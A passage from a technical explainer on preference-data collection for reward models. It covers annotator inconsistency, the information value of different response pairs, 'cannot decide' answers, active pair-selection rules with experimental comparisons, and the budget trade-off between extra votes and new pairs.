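| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Both groups | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

If people could answer only A or B, and each answer independently had the same chance of matching a stable preference, 68% agreement would put that chance at 80%. The real figure is harder to estimate because some people may have switched to "about the same" without reversing their choice. The gap between the two groups is also uncertain. If stated strength made no difference, samples this small would still produce a gap at least this wide about one time in six.

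The researchers had picked pairs of responses that differed substantially, so near-identical responses can't explain much of this inconsistency. A likelier explanation is that each response was better in some ways and worse in others, since personal details can make an answer both more relevant and more intrusive. The researchers responded by training and testing their model only on the 291 of 821 judgments of "much better", although the other 530 had also cost money.

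Most of that money pays for reading. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators took an average of 419 seconds to choose between two long responses to a deliberately difficult question. At $14 an hour, the rate in the memory study, that is about $1.63 a pair. When they also marked the passages they liked and disliked, the average rose to 455 seconds, only 9% more. In *DAPPER* (Kadokawa, Frey and colleagues, 2025), people comparing short videos of walking robots took about 7 seconds, or 3 cents at the same rate. These averages mix close pairs with clear ones, so they don't show whether ambiguous comparisons take longer. But an annotator has to read both responses even if the resulting label is nearly random.

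### How much one label can teach

To compare pairs, it helps to calculate how precisely a label pins down the reward model's weights. Take a reward model with a single weight w, and let x be the difference between the two responses in the feature it measures. The margin is wx, so the probability of preferring response A is p = σ(wx). Let y be 1 if the label favours A and 0 if it favours B. As w changes, the logarithm of the probability of the label changes at the rate (y − p)x. Statisticians define the information in a label as the average square of this rate. The average of (y − p)² is p(1 − p), so

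information = x² × p(1 − p)

After n labels on pairs of this kind, the standard error of the estimated weight is about 1/√(n × information). For a true weight of 1:

| Feature difference x | Better response wins | Information | Labels for a standard error of 0.1 | Information if 5% of labels are slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52% | 0.0025 | 40,100 | 0.0020 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 509 | 0.15 |
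| 2.4 | 92% | 0.44 | 228 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 99% | 0.17 | 602 | 0.017 |

Labels on near-identical responses provide almost no information. At $1.30 a label, the 228 labels in the third row cost about $300, while the 40,100 in the first cost about $52,000. The factor p(1 − p) is largest at 50%, which is the usual argument for labeling pairs whose winner the model can't predict. That argument works if x is fixed, but if the developer can choose x, a larger difference increases x² faster than it reduces p(1 − p) until the margin reaches about 2.4, where the better response wins about 92% of the time. (At the peak, the margin m satisfies m × tanh(m/2) = 2.)

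This optimum is hard to use because the ideal difference is 2.4/w, and w is the weight the developer is trying to estimate. The last column assumes that annotators mistakenly record the opposite of their choice 5% of the time, and that the developer knows this rate. The easiest pairs then provide 90% less information, because they reveal the size of the weight only through the rare cases where an annotator prefers the worse response, and recording mistakes look the same as those cases. The best pairs are now slightly harder ones, where annotators truly prefer the better response about 88% of the time.

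### Pairs that are close because their merits conflict

With two features, a pair can be close to 50% and still differ a great deal. Suppose a reward model scores completeness and brevity, and each has a true weight of 1. The developer wants to know how the two trade off, which is the difference between the weights, and how strongly they matter overall, which is their sum. The information about each is:

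trade-off: p(1 − p) × (x₁ − x₂)² / 4

overall strength: p(1 − p) × (x₁ + x₂)² / 4

Here x₁ and x₂ are response A's advantages in completeness and brevity.

| Pair | x₁ | x₂ | A wins | Information on trade-off | Information on overall strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical | 0.1 | −0.1 | 50% | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Conflicting merits | 3 | −3 | 50% | 2.25 | 0 |
| A better in both | 1.2 | 1.2 | 92% | 0 | 0.11 |

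Annotators would split evenly on the top two pairs, but a label on the conflicting pair gives 900 times as much information about the trade-off as a label on the other. A developer who filtered pairs by agreement rate alone would therefore discard the most useful pair along with the least useful one.

These formulas imply that the developer should make the contrast as extreme as possible, but real annotators probably don't behave as the formulas assume. Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026), in *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, argue that people also give unreliable answers about very different items, because they lack a common basis for comparing them. In their model, the noise in a judgment grows with each item's distance from what the person ideally wants, so the best pairs differ by a moderate amount. This assumption about people is plausible, since someone comparing a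 one-line answer with a ten-page report may have no settled view of how to weigh brevity against detail.

Nadagouda and colleagues also use a more general measure, which separates the model's uncertainty from the annotator's:

information = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty that would remain if the preference were known

Suppose the developer considers two sets of weights equally likely, (2, 1) and (1, 2). On the conflicting pair, one set gives A a 95% chance of winning and the other gives it 5%. The model can't predict the answer, but an annotator with either set of weights would nearly always give the same answer, so a label provides about 0.72 bits of information about the weights, out of a possible 1. The near-identical pair provides about 0.002 bits, because knowing the weights would barely help predict the answer. The pair in which A is better at both provides nothing,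 because both sets of weights give the same prediction. Several active selection methods use this measure or a similar one.

If annotators want different things, a close pair can be very informative about each of them, but a reward model with a single score can only learn some average of their wishes. Learning even that average requires responses that differ on what the annotators disagree about. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a chatbot user struggling with a loss. Some people would want a reply that affirms their faith and others a secular one, but if the model writes only secular replies, no number of labels will reveal this difference.

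Their survey suggests that the problem is common. They showed 15,000 people in five countries hand-picked responses that expressed different values, and people's choices varied widely within every country. They then had 21 language models answer the same prompts. On average, only 15% of the sets of four responses sampled in the usual way contained at least one that expressed traditional values. Asking a single model to write four responses representing diverse values raised this to 60%. The researchers used this method to collect 233,319 human comparisons, with at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 sets of responses. Data like this can be used to measure how much people disagree about the same responses.

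### Hard decisions against easy ones

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give a theoretical argument for learning preferences from hard decisions. They consider someone who makes yes-or-no decisions without knowing all the facts, such as a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient for a heart attack.

The same reasoning applies to an annotator choosing between a confident answer and one that declines to commit. Let q be the probability, given what she can check, that the confident answer is correct. Suppose she considers accepting a wrong answer four times as bad as passing over a right one. She minimizes her expected loss by choosing the confident answer whenever q is at least c = 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. Each choice shows whether q is above or below c, so choices with q close to 0.8 locate c most precisely. If she can verify every answer,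 q is always 0 or 1, and she makes the same choices whether c is 0.2 or 0.8. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can reliably recover c from such choices, however many there are.

They also prove how many decisions are enough to estimate c to within ε with probability 1 − δ:

number of decisions ≥ ln(2/δ) / (d × ε)

Here d measures how densely the values of q fall around c. If they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, d is 1, and 74 decisions locate c to within 0.05 with 95% probability. If only a tenth as many values fall near c, the same precision takes 738 decisions. In general, no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

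The proof assumes that the developer knows q for each decision and that the annotator applies her threshold without error, conditions that annotation rarely meets. Laidlaw and Russell extend the result to people who ignore some of the evidence, but such people still behave consistently, unlike the annotators in the memory study. With Bradley–Terry noise, halving the error takes four times as many labels, compared with twice as many in the formula above. But this noise also makes hard decisions less essential, since occasional upsets on easier pairs reveal the size of the margin. The slip column shows that a developer shouldn't rely on this for very easy pairs.

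Kadokawa and colleagues argue for asking questions that people find easy. In their experiment, five people watched a reference video of a walking robot and chose which of two other robots came closer to it in body height and tilt, or answered that they couldn't decide. Each person judged 105 pairs. When the two robots were almost equally far from the reference, people couldn't decide in about 60% of cases. When the difference was large enough, they always could. People who did choose were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difficulty. A hundred of the hardest questions would produce about 40 labels, with up to eight of them wrong. The robots in a hard pair could still look different, because one could be too tall and the other too tilted by the same amount.

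The researchers then trained simulated robots on answers from a simulated annotator who couldn't judge close pairs. Their method favours pairs that the annotator can probably tell apart. With the least discerning annotator, a version that didn't reward distinguishable behaviour while training the robots needed more than three times as many questions as the full method, and a standard method didn't succeed within the limit of 2,000. The full method's advantage over the standard one was smaller when the annotator could judge almost every pair. Part of that advantage came from comparing separately trained robots, whose behaviour differed more.

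The two arguments suit different goals. The robots had to reach one target, and the reward model learned nothing from pairs the annotator couldn't judge, so clear questions were the natural choice. A reward model for text has to weigh qualities against each other, because training pushes the policy towards whatever scores highest, including answers that are more complete but less brief. Pairs in which one response is better in every way can't show how much brevity to give up for completeness. The best pairs for learning this have large, easily visible differences, with each response better in some ways. Near-identical pairs don't help with either goal.

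### What "equal" and "cannot decide" add

If annotators must choose, a developer can't tell a preference from a guess. Flanigan and Si looked for signs of indecision in interviews where 20 people each talked through three choices about who should receive a kidney. Eighteen showed at least one sign, such as hedging or going back and forth. In earlier experiments they cite, people often reported indecision when given the option.

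To see what forced answers might cost, Flanigan and Si simulated people who weighed five features of each candidate, and tried three ways in which people might answer when undecided. The table shows how much value was lost by following the learned weights, as a share of the range between the best and worst choices:

| How an undecided person answers | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
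| Flips a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows their most important consideration | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the candidate most like themselves | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, so forced answers may do little harm in ordinary use. The worst cases matter more for a reward model, since training tends to push the policy toward responses that the reward model overrates.

In a second simulation, people could report that they were undecided. With a moderate amount of indecision, learning from the undecided answers as well as the choices gave a total error in the learned weights of 0.014 after 100 questions, out of a maximum of 2. Discarding the undecided answers gave an error of 0.34. Forcing people to choose gave 0.16, even though these simulated people answered exactly as the Bradley–Terry model predicts. The advantage of using undecided answers disappeared only when people were undecided about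 nearly everything.

Indecision is informative because it puts both an upper and a lower bound on the margin. Suppose an annotator says she can't decide whenever the margin is below 0.5 in either direction. If she says so about the conflicting pair, her weights for completeness and brevity differ by less than 0.17. If she has to choose and picks the more complete answer, the developer learns only that completeness probably matters to her at least as much as brevity.

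Real reports are unlikely to follow such a sharp rule. Suppose instead that annotators perceive the margin with ordinary Bradley–Terry noise and answer "equal" when the perceived difference is below a threshold, set so that a balanced pair gets each of the three answers a third of the time. Allowing "equal" then adds 19% to the information about the margin of a balanced pair, and about 71% for a pair where the better response would win 92% of forced choices. The second gain is larger because an "equal" answer on such a pair is strong evidence of a smaller margin. Both gains are useful but much smaller than those in the simulation, where the learner also chose its questions to suit the answers it could get.

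Developers should treat "equal" as a judgment about one pair of responses. On public arena sites, where visitors compare two chatbots, draws make up 30% to 40% of the votes. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) found that rating systems predicted results 1% to 3% better if they ignored draws when updating the chatbots' ratings. Two chatbots can tie on an easy question because both answer it correctly, even if one is much better overall.

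A rating of zero can also hide disagreement. HelpSteer3's annotators had no "equal" option, so its zeros come from averaging ratings that favoured different responses. Wang and colleagues leave these pairs out of training, so their reward models are never trained on an example that should have a margin near zero. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested how reward models trained on majority labels score such pairs. When annotators agreed on a preference, a model trained on MultiPref gave the response it scored higher an average probability of 0.79. When most annotators had called the pair a tie, it still gave one response 0.66, which is a margin of about 0.7. With β at 0.5, that margin would nearly quadruple the odds of that response in policy training. This model dates from 2024, but the error came from the labels, so a larger model trained on the same labels could repeat it.

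It therefore seems worth letting annotators answer "cannot decide" and then asking whether the responses are nearly the same or each is better in its own way. Distinguishing indifference from conflict made almost no difference to the speed of learning in Flanigan and Si's simulation, but it still affects what the developer should do next. If the responses are nearly the same, the developer should stop paying for labels on that pair and write a pair with a stronger contrast. If each is better in its own way, labeling more pairs with the same trade-off in different proportions would show where annotators' preferences switch. The follow-up question should add little to the cost, since the annotator has already read both responses.

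## Selecting the pairs to send to annotators

Developers who know which contrast their dataset lacks can write the pairs themselves. More often, developers have a large pool of prompts and sampled responses and must decide which pairs to label. The simplest method is to draw pairs at random. Active selection instead uses a model's current estimates, usually in rounds. The developer trains a reward model on the labels so far, ranks the unlabelled pairs by some rule, sends the top-ranked pairs to annotators, and repeats. In experiments, active selection has often shown little or no advantage over random sampling.

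### How the rules choose

Random sampling gives every pair in the pool the same probability of going to an annotator, so it picks mostly common kinds of pair. If 2% of the pairs in the pool contain a fabricated citation, about 2% of the newly labeled pairs will too.

A popular active rule looks for close contests:

pick the pair with the lowest |r(A) − r(B)|

One rule selects the pairs for which the reward model's prediction is closest to 50%. It doesn't distinguish between pairs that involve a trade-off the model hasn't learned to weigh and pairs of nearly identical responses.

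Disagreement within an ensemble can help. The developer trains several reward models on the same labels from different random starting points. If a share v of them favours response A, the rule is:

pick the pair with the highest v(1 − v)

With five models, a three-to-two split gives 0.24, a four-to-one split gives 0.16 and a unanimous vote gives 0. But counting votes ignores how far apart the predictions are. Five models with predictions between 49% and 51% can split as evenly as five with predictions between 5% and 95%, although only the wide split shows that a label would be very informative. The information measure described earlier, which subtracts the uncertainty that would remain if the preference were known, avoids this problem, and developers can calculate it from the same ensemble.

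D-optimal design comes from the statistics of planned experiments. It aims to pin down all the reward model's weights together, so it favours pairs that differ in ways the existing labels haven't covered. Each pair has a vector z, which lists the differences between the two responses' features. For text, the features are usually a language model's internal representation. The labels collected so far give an information matrix:

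H = the sum of p(1 − p) z zᵀ over all labelled pairs

Here p is the predicted probability that an annotator prefers response A. The larger the determinant of H, the smaller the region of weights that still fit the labels. A new pair multiplies the determinant by 1 + p(1 − p)s², where s is the standard error of that pair's predicted margin (s² = zᵀH⁻¹z). The rule is therefore:

pick the pair with the highest p(1 − p)s²

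Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that uncertainty about a margin doesn't matter if the whole plausible range lies on one side of zero, because the model already knows the winner. Their rule combines uncertainty with closeness:

pick the pair with the highest c × s − |r(A) − r(B)|

The constant c sets how many standard errors count as plausible. The result is the amount by which the range would have to shrink to exclude zero, and it is positive only if the model might still have the wrong winner. Zhao and Jun show how many labels this can save in a simple case with d unrelated pairs, where one pair has a tiny true margin ε and the rest have a true margin of 1. Always labeling the most uncertain pair cycles through all the pairs and takes on the order of d/ε² labels to settle every winner, while the combined rule takes on the order of d + 1/ε².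 With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Five pairs and three different choices

Suppose a reward model scores two features, level of detail and quality of sources, and currently gives each a weight of 1. Most of the labelled pairs so far differed in detail, so H has 20 on its diagonal for detail, 2 for sources and zeros elsewhere. For a pair that differs by x₁ in detail and x₂ in sources:

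predicted margin = x₁ + x₂

s² = x₁²/20 + x₂²/2

The pool contains five pairs, and c is 2:

| Pair | x₁ | x₂ | Predicted margin | s | D-optimal score, p(1 − p)s² | Combined score, 2s − margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Nearly identical | 0.2 | −0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.002 | 0.07 |
| 2. Nearly identical | 0.2 | −0.05 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.001 | −0.04 |
| 3. More detail, worse sources | 1.3 | −1 | 0.30 | 0.76 | 0.143 | 1.23 |
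| 4. Better sources | 0 | 2 | 2.00 | 1.41 | 0.210 | 0.83 |
| 5. Much more detail | 4 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.89 | 0.014 | −2.21 |

For pair 4, s² is 2²/2 = 2, so s is 1.41. A margin of 2 gives p = 0.88 and p(1 − p) = 0.105. The D-optimal score is 0.105 × 2 = 0.21, and the combined score is 2 × 1.41 − 2 = 0.83.

The smallest-margin rule picks pair 1, D-optimal design picks pair 4, and the combined rule picks pair 3. Pair 1 is a poor choice because, by the D-optimal measure, labeling it is less than a hundredth as useful as labeling pair 4. The choice between pairs 3 and 4 is harder. The margin plausibly lies between −1.2 and 1.8 for pair 3 and between −0.8 and 4.8 for pair 4, so the size of the margin is less certain for pair 4 even though its winner is more certain.

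Choosing the best of several responses requires knowing only which one wins. But policy training also depends on the size of each margin, and the combined rule stops requesting labels on a pair once the winner is clear, even if the margin could be anywhere from 1 to 4. The rule would also pick pair 4 if the constant c were above about 2.6. The confidence range in Zhao and Jun's proofs corresponds to a c of about 7 if the existing labels cover 100 distinct pairs and the developer wants 95% confidence.

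### Rules that look for a large gap

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, look for pairs in which one response is probably much better than the other. For each prompt, they have 30 language models write a response, and their rules choose two of the 30. An ensemble of small networks estimates a mean score and a spread for each response. Adding a multiple of the spread to the mean gives an upper bound, and subtracting it gives a lower bound. Their DeltaUCB rule is:

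pick the pair with the highest σ(upper(A) − lower(B))

Suppose three responses have scores of 2 ± 0.5, 0 ± 2 and −1 ± 0.3. The best response has an upper bound of 2.5, so its largest possible lead is 4.5 over the second response and 3.8 over the third. DeltaUCB therefore pairs it with the second, which has a higher mean score than the third but could be as low as −2, compared with −1.3 for the third.

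Double reverse Thompson sampling (DRTS) selects pairs similar to those selected using bounds, but it uses random draws instead, which keeps the choices varied. It draws one plausible set of scores from the ensemble and takes the response with the highest score, then draws another set and takes the response with the lowest.

A rule like DeltaUCB would pick pair 5 from the pool of five because its margin plus 2s is the largest. The model predicts this pair's winner with the most confidence, and the pair's D-optimal score is only 0.014. If the formulas captured everything that makes a label useful, choosing pairs with large gaps would waste money.

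### What the experiments found

Melikidze and colleagues tested their rules on about 60,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. A language model acted as the labeller, scoring each response from 1 to 5 for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and how well it followed instructions. On each resulting dataset, they trained a reward model with 8 billion parameters, which they tested on the benchmark RewardBench 2. They also trained a policy of the same size with DPO and tested it on mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. These were the gains over the starting model, in percentage points:

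| How the pairs were chosen | Reward model | DPO policy, average |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 27.8 | 4.6 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 29.7 | 1.6 |
| Two responses that are probably good (double Thompson sampling) | 22.4 | 2.3 |
| DRTS | 31.2 | 12.7 |
| DeltaUCB | 33.9 | 12.0 |
| Always a large Qwen model against a small one | 10.0 | 13.7 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences under 2 points for reward models and under 0.8 points for policies as noise. By that standard, both of their rules beat random sampling, but InfoMax didn't clearly beat it for reward models. Choosing two good responses did worse than random sampling, probably because there was little difference between them to learn from.

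They report matching or beating other methods with as little as one-sixth of the data, but this figure comes from DPO, where 5,000 to 10,000 selected pairs beat 60,000 random ones. Reward models needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset built without active selection, or about a third fewer labels. At $1.30 a label, 20,000 fewer labels would save $26,000, minus the cost of generating 30 responses per prompt. The gains also depended on the prompts. On prompts from Skywork, a dataset curated for reward models, training on the original pairs produced a better reward model than training on the actively selected ones.

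Zhao and Jun tested their combined rule on the Anthropic HH data, a set of human judgments of helpfulness and harmlessness. They represented the text with a fixed 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and trained only a final layer to produce the score. They added labels in batches of 50 and averaged the results over 50 runs. The combined rule gave higher accuracy on held-out pairs than random sampling and four other active rules. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, while the smallest-margin rule lagged early and nearly caught up. When used to pick one of eight responses, the reward models trained with the combined rule also picked responses that scored higher on two other reward models, although some of the confidence intervals included zero.

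*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that an active selection rule gave no consistent improvement in win rate over random pairs. The rule chose the prompts on which the policy's responses varied most, then the pairs with the largest predicted margins. The experiments trained policies of up to 7 billion parameters with online DPO, which collects new pairs from the policy as it learns, and reward models and GPT-5 models supplied the labels. Active selection made each cycle of selection and training take about 20 times as long.

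Active selection prevented some failures. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to be harmless, using a safety reward model as the labeller, its average score on general benchmarks fell by 9.6 points with random pairs and stayed about the same with active selection. The drop with random pairs had a standard deviation of 15.9 points because a few runs collapsed. The differences were much smaller for two stronger models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-3B.

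In robotics, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) compared five ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty on 12 simulated tasks. Each small network started with 8 labels and could receive 60 more, for pairs drawn from a pool of 150,000. A program generated the labels from the true reward, and roughly 5% to 15% of them were wrong. Three of the five methods learned significantly faster when pairs were selected by the information measure than when they were selected at random. The ensemble of five networks gained most. When Zhou and Biyik repeated the comparison with crowdsourced human labels, none of the five methods did better with active selection than with random pairs.

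#### The 2024 advice to label close pairs early

Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, recommended almost the reverse of DeltaUCB. They trained an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model with DPO, sampled eight responses to each of 20,000 prompts, and had a reward model label the selected pairs. Pairs with the smallest predicted margins produced the best policies, followed by random pairs and then pairs with the largest margins. Training on the 15,000 pairs with the smallest margins worked better than training on all 20,000. When they selected pairs over several rounds, using more of the labeling budget in the early rounds worked best.

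Later results make this hard to recommend as a general rule. In Zhao and Jun's experiment, the smallest-margin rule was weakest early on, and Melikidze and colleagues got their best results from large gaps. In the 2024 experiment, even the "early" rounds of selection came after the model had trained on 10,000 labelled pairs.

### Why the studies disagree

The type of labeller explains part of the difference. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, the labeller was a reward model, a fixed program that favoured one response even when the two were almost equal, so its labels on close pairs revealed its finer preferences. People's labels on the same pairs might have been nearly random. Active selection can still work with human labels, as the combined rule did on the Anthropic HH data. But Zhou and Biyik bought only 60 labels, from a crowd whose members may have had different preferences, and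 none of their models fitted the human labels well, even when the pairs were chosen at random.

The candidate pool probably matters even more. Choosing pairs with large gaps worked when 30 different models wrote the responses, so the pool contained real differences in quality. Yang and colleagues sampled all eight responses from one policy. The policy's own scores agreed with the labeller on about 61% to 63% of the pairs with the largest margins and about 54% to 55% of those with the smallest, so a large predicted margin was only weak evidence of a large true margin. Oh and colleagues also looked for large margins among one policy's responses, the approach that had done worst in 2024. Their result is good evidence against that rule in online DPO, but it provides little evidence about D-optimal design or the combined rule.

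Selection also depends on what the starting model has learned. Oh and colleagues started the policy from the same weights as the reference policy. DPO calculates scores from the ratio between the two, so every predicted margin was exactly zero at the first step and became informative only as training went on. Another reason they suggest for the lack of improvement is that modern language models have already learned so much that random responses are enough to steer them. If so, active selection should help more in specialist subjects where the starting model is weak, but none of these experiments tested that.

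Finally, the studies measured different outcomes. Pairing a large Qwen model with a small one gave the best DPO policy in the table and by far the worst reward model. In the robot experiments, active selection improved predictions of held-out labels, but policies trained on the resulting reward models performed about equally well. When Oh and colleagues used a weak reward model as both labeller and judge, they saw win rates above 90% from policies whose general abilities had fallen by more than 10 points. For someone buying labels for a text reward model, the most relevant results are the RewardBench 2 scores from Melikidze and colleagues and the held-out accuracy from Zhao and Jun. Both favour active selection, but only one used human labels.

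### Chasing noise

If annotators are almost indifferent about a pair, labelling it doesn't remove it from the top of a smallest-margin list. Suppose the true margin of pairs like pair 1 is 0.1. A thousand labels on them would split about 525 to 475, the model would keep predicting nearly 50%, and the rule would select more such pairs in the next round.

D-optimal design and the information measure largely avoid near-identical responses, but they can still select pairs whose labels are noisy for other reasons. The formulas assume that all annotators have the same preferences and make only Bradley–Terry errors. If two groups of annotators want opposite things, the members of an ensemble may keep disagreeing about the pairs that divide them, and the developer will keep paying for labels on a disagreement that a single score can't resolve. This may have happened with the crowdsourced robot labels.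 A developer can check for this problem by comparing how often annotators answer "cannot decide" on selected pairs and on random ones. If the rate is much higher on selected pairs, the selection rule is probably favoring ambiguous pairs.

Nadagouda and colleagues account for the annotator's reliability when choosing pairs. Their method calculates an ideal pair, with one item on either side of the current estimate of what the person wants. The two items are a moderate distance apart in the direction where that estimate is least certain. If the developer can't write new items, the method chooses a substitute from the pool. Replacing each item separately with its nearest neighbour may produce a pair that tests something else, so the method compares whole pairs with the ideal one.

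### Batches full of near-duplicates

Annotation companies deliver labels in batches, so the developer must choose many pairs before seeing any of their labels. A rule that scores each pair separately tends to fill the batch with similar pairs. The smallest-margin rule, for example, would choose pairs 1 and 2 from the pool of five for a batch of two, even though their responses are nearly identical.

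Zhao and Jun produced the same failure on a larger scale. Their synthetic pool had 60 easy pairs that differed in many directions and 40 hard pairs that were small variations on the same contrast. The smallest-margin rule mostly selected the hard pairs. Even after 20,000 labels, it had determined the winners of far fewer pairs than the other methods because it had hardly sampled the other directions.

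With D-optimal design, the developer can update H after choosing each pair, without waiting for the label, because the update depends only on z and the predicted probability. Each update lowers the scores of similar pairs, but sometimes only slightly. After the developer chooses pair 4, the score of an identical pair drops from 0.21 to 0.17, still above the 0.12 for pair 3. If the pool contained many copies of pair 4, the rule would select sixteen of them before pair 3. Selecting that many makes sense if the two features describe everything that matters about a response. But in a real dataset, sixteen variations on one prompt would also share its wording and subject, and the reward model might learn those instead.

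One simple remedy is to limit the number of pairs per prompt. Melikidze and colleagues take one pair from each prompt, so a single prompt can't fill a batch, although similar prompts can still produce similar pairs. Developers could also group the pool by subject and limit the number of pairs taken from each group.

### Starting with no labels

Active selection depends on the model's estimates, which are close to meaningless before the first labels arrive. *Cold-Start Active Preference Learning in Socio-Economic Domains* (Fayazbakhsh, Ataee and Fazli, 2025) cites several benchmarks from other kinds of machine learning in which random sampling beat well-known active rules when the budget was small and there were no initial labels. One reason is that active rules tend to pick outliers, and a model trained on outliers makes poor choices in the next round.

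Their remedy is to train the model on invented labels first. They use principal component analysis to find the direction in which the items vary most, and label pairs by their order along it. On data about credit, careers and social status, with a simulated labeller, this worked better than starting active selection from scratch. It seems riskier for text, because responses could well vary most in length, and the reward model would then start by judging responses by length, a shortcut that developers try to remove.

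D-optimal design is a safer way to start because it can run without labels. If the developer sets every prediction to 50%, the rule spreads the pairs over the feature space. The developer can switch to the combined rule once the model makes useful predictions. This fits Zhao and Jun's experiment, where D-optimal design did well early and then stalled. The number of labels needed before the switch depends on the number of features. Zhao and Jun started their synthetic test with five labels per feature, or 75 in total. At that rate, a representation with 2,000 features would need 10,000 labels, more than many projects can afford.

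### When random sampling is the better default

In these conditions, random sampling is likely to be the better choice:

- There is no reward model trained on similar data, and the budget covers only a few hundred labels.
- All the responses come from the current policy, and the prompts already resemble those it will face.
- Annotators often disagree, and the developer doesn't yet know why.
- Labels are cheap. At 1.5 cents for an AI label, saving 20,000 labels saves only $300, which may not pay for the extra responses and computing time.
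- The same labels must also show how often annotators disagree, or how accurate the reward model is, across the whole pool. Selected pairs give a biased answer to both.

Random sampling also finds mistakes that the reward model makes with confidence. If the model has learned to favour length, it may prefer a long answer with a fabricated citation by a large margin, and a rule that selects pairs with small margins or high disagreement will skip that pair. Developers who use active selection should therefore still choose part of every batch at random.

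A developer can improve random sampling by changing what the pool contains. For example, sampling equal numbers of pairs from coding, medical and creative prompts gives the rarer kinds of prompt more labels without relying on a model's estimates. Active selection helps most when human labels are expensive, the pool contains responses from many different models, and an existing reward model already predicts preferences reasonably well.

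## Buying a second label or a new pair

A developer who knows which pairs are worth labelling still has to decide how many people should label each one. Developers usually combine several labels by majority vote, which records the response that most annotators preferred.

### A budget of 12,000 labels

Suppose the developer can afford 12,000 labels, and each annotator picks the better response 75% of the time. If three annotators label the same pair, the probability that at least two of them are right is:

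0.75³ + 3 × 0.75² × 0.25 = 0.84

The developer can therefore have 12,000 pairs with labels that are 75% accurate, or 4,000 pairs with labels that are 84% accurate. To compare the two, count each correct label as +1 and each wrong one as −1. With N labels of accuracy a, the total is N(2a − 1) on average, and chance moves it up or down by at most about √N. Squaring the ratio of the two gives a rough measure of signal:

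signal = N × (2a − 1)²

Labels chosen by tossing a coin score zero, and perfect labels score one per pair.

| Plan | Pairs | Accuracy of the labels | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label per pair | 12,000 | 75% | 3,000 |
| Majority of three | 4,000 | 84% | 1,891 |
| Majority of five | 2,400 | 90% | 1,509 |

Majority voting does badly here because many of the votes are wasted. All three annotators agree on 44% of the pairs, and those labels are right 96% of the time. On the rest, they split two to one, and the majority label is right only 75% of the time. That is no more accurate than a single label, although the developer has paid for three.

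Ordering a third label only if the first two disagree gives the same majority labels as always ordering three, but uses an average of 2.4 votes per pair and raises the signal to about 2,390. *Minority Reports*, a 2025 study of annotation costs, tested a more elaborate policy for skipping redundant votes on two large sets of annotation records. The policy cut costs by 35% and kept more than 99.9% of the majority labels.

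So far, the pairs themselves have been free. If preparing a pair costs as much as c labels, the signal per unit of money is:

one label per pair: 0.25 / (c + 1)

majority of three: 0.47 / (c + 3)

Majority voting is the better use of money once the cost of producing a new pair, c, is above about 1.25 labels, or $1.62 at $1.30 a label. If the developer orders the third vote only when needed, the threshold drops to about 0.54, or 71 cents. Sampling two responses from an existing model usually costs less than that, but a matched pair that someone has to write and check by hand could easily cost more.

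The calculation assumes that every pair has a right answer, that annotators are equally accurate on all pairs and make mistakes independently, and that each new pair is as useful as the last. The first assumption fails for ambiguous comparisons, where more votes only give a more precise estimate of how annotators are split. The last fails when the pool is full of near-duplicates, because a new pair then adds little information.

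The comparison also changes if the developer keeps the votes as a fraction, so that a two-to-one split becomes a training target of 0.67 instead of 1. Because every vote then counts separately, 12,000 votes give a signal of 3,000 under either plan. Single labels then have only the advantage of covering 8,000 more pairs, and any cost of preparing pairs favours repetition. *How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) reaches a related conclusion in a theoretical model, where methods that use every vote learn faster if they describe the labelling process correctly or can learn it, while methods that use majority labels learn more slowly but are more robust.

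### How many votes make a reliable label

With the same assumptions, these are the votes needed for a majority label that is right about 95% of the time:

| Accuracy of one annotator | Votes | Cost per pair at $1.30 a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 7 | $9.10 |
| 70% | 15 | $19.50 |
| 55% | About 270 | About $350 |

If annotators are each right 70% of the time, a majority vote of fifteen is right about 95% of the time. If they are right only 55% of the time, clearer instructions, better annotators or a different pair would be cheaper than voting.

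A simple majority vote can also be less accurate than the best annotator alone. Suppose one annotator is right 95% of the time and two others 60%. Their majority is right only 82% of the time, so the developer would do better to ignore the two weaker annotators. In *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift*, Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues (2025) work out how noisy annotators can be before majority vote stops being the best way to recover the labels.

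### What the budget experiments found

The closest experiment to the 12,000-label example is several years old and doesn't involve preferences. Chen, Yu and Bowman (2021), in *Clean or Annotate*, spent 12,000 labels in three ways on four language tasks:

- One label on each of 12,000 examples.
- Three labels on each of 4,000 examples, with a majority vote.
- One label on each of 10,000 examples, then two more on the 1,000 that a model trained on those labels fitted worst.

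They trained language models of up to 750 million parameters, along with a much simpler word-based model. These are the average scores:

| Task | 12,000 × 1 | 4,000 × 3 | 10,000 × 1, then 1,000 × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting offensive text | 81.5 | 80.4 | 81.6 |
| Judging whether one sentence follows from another | 58.7 | 56.9 | 59.1 |
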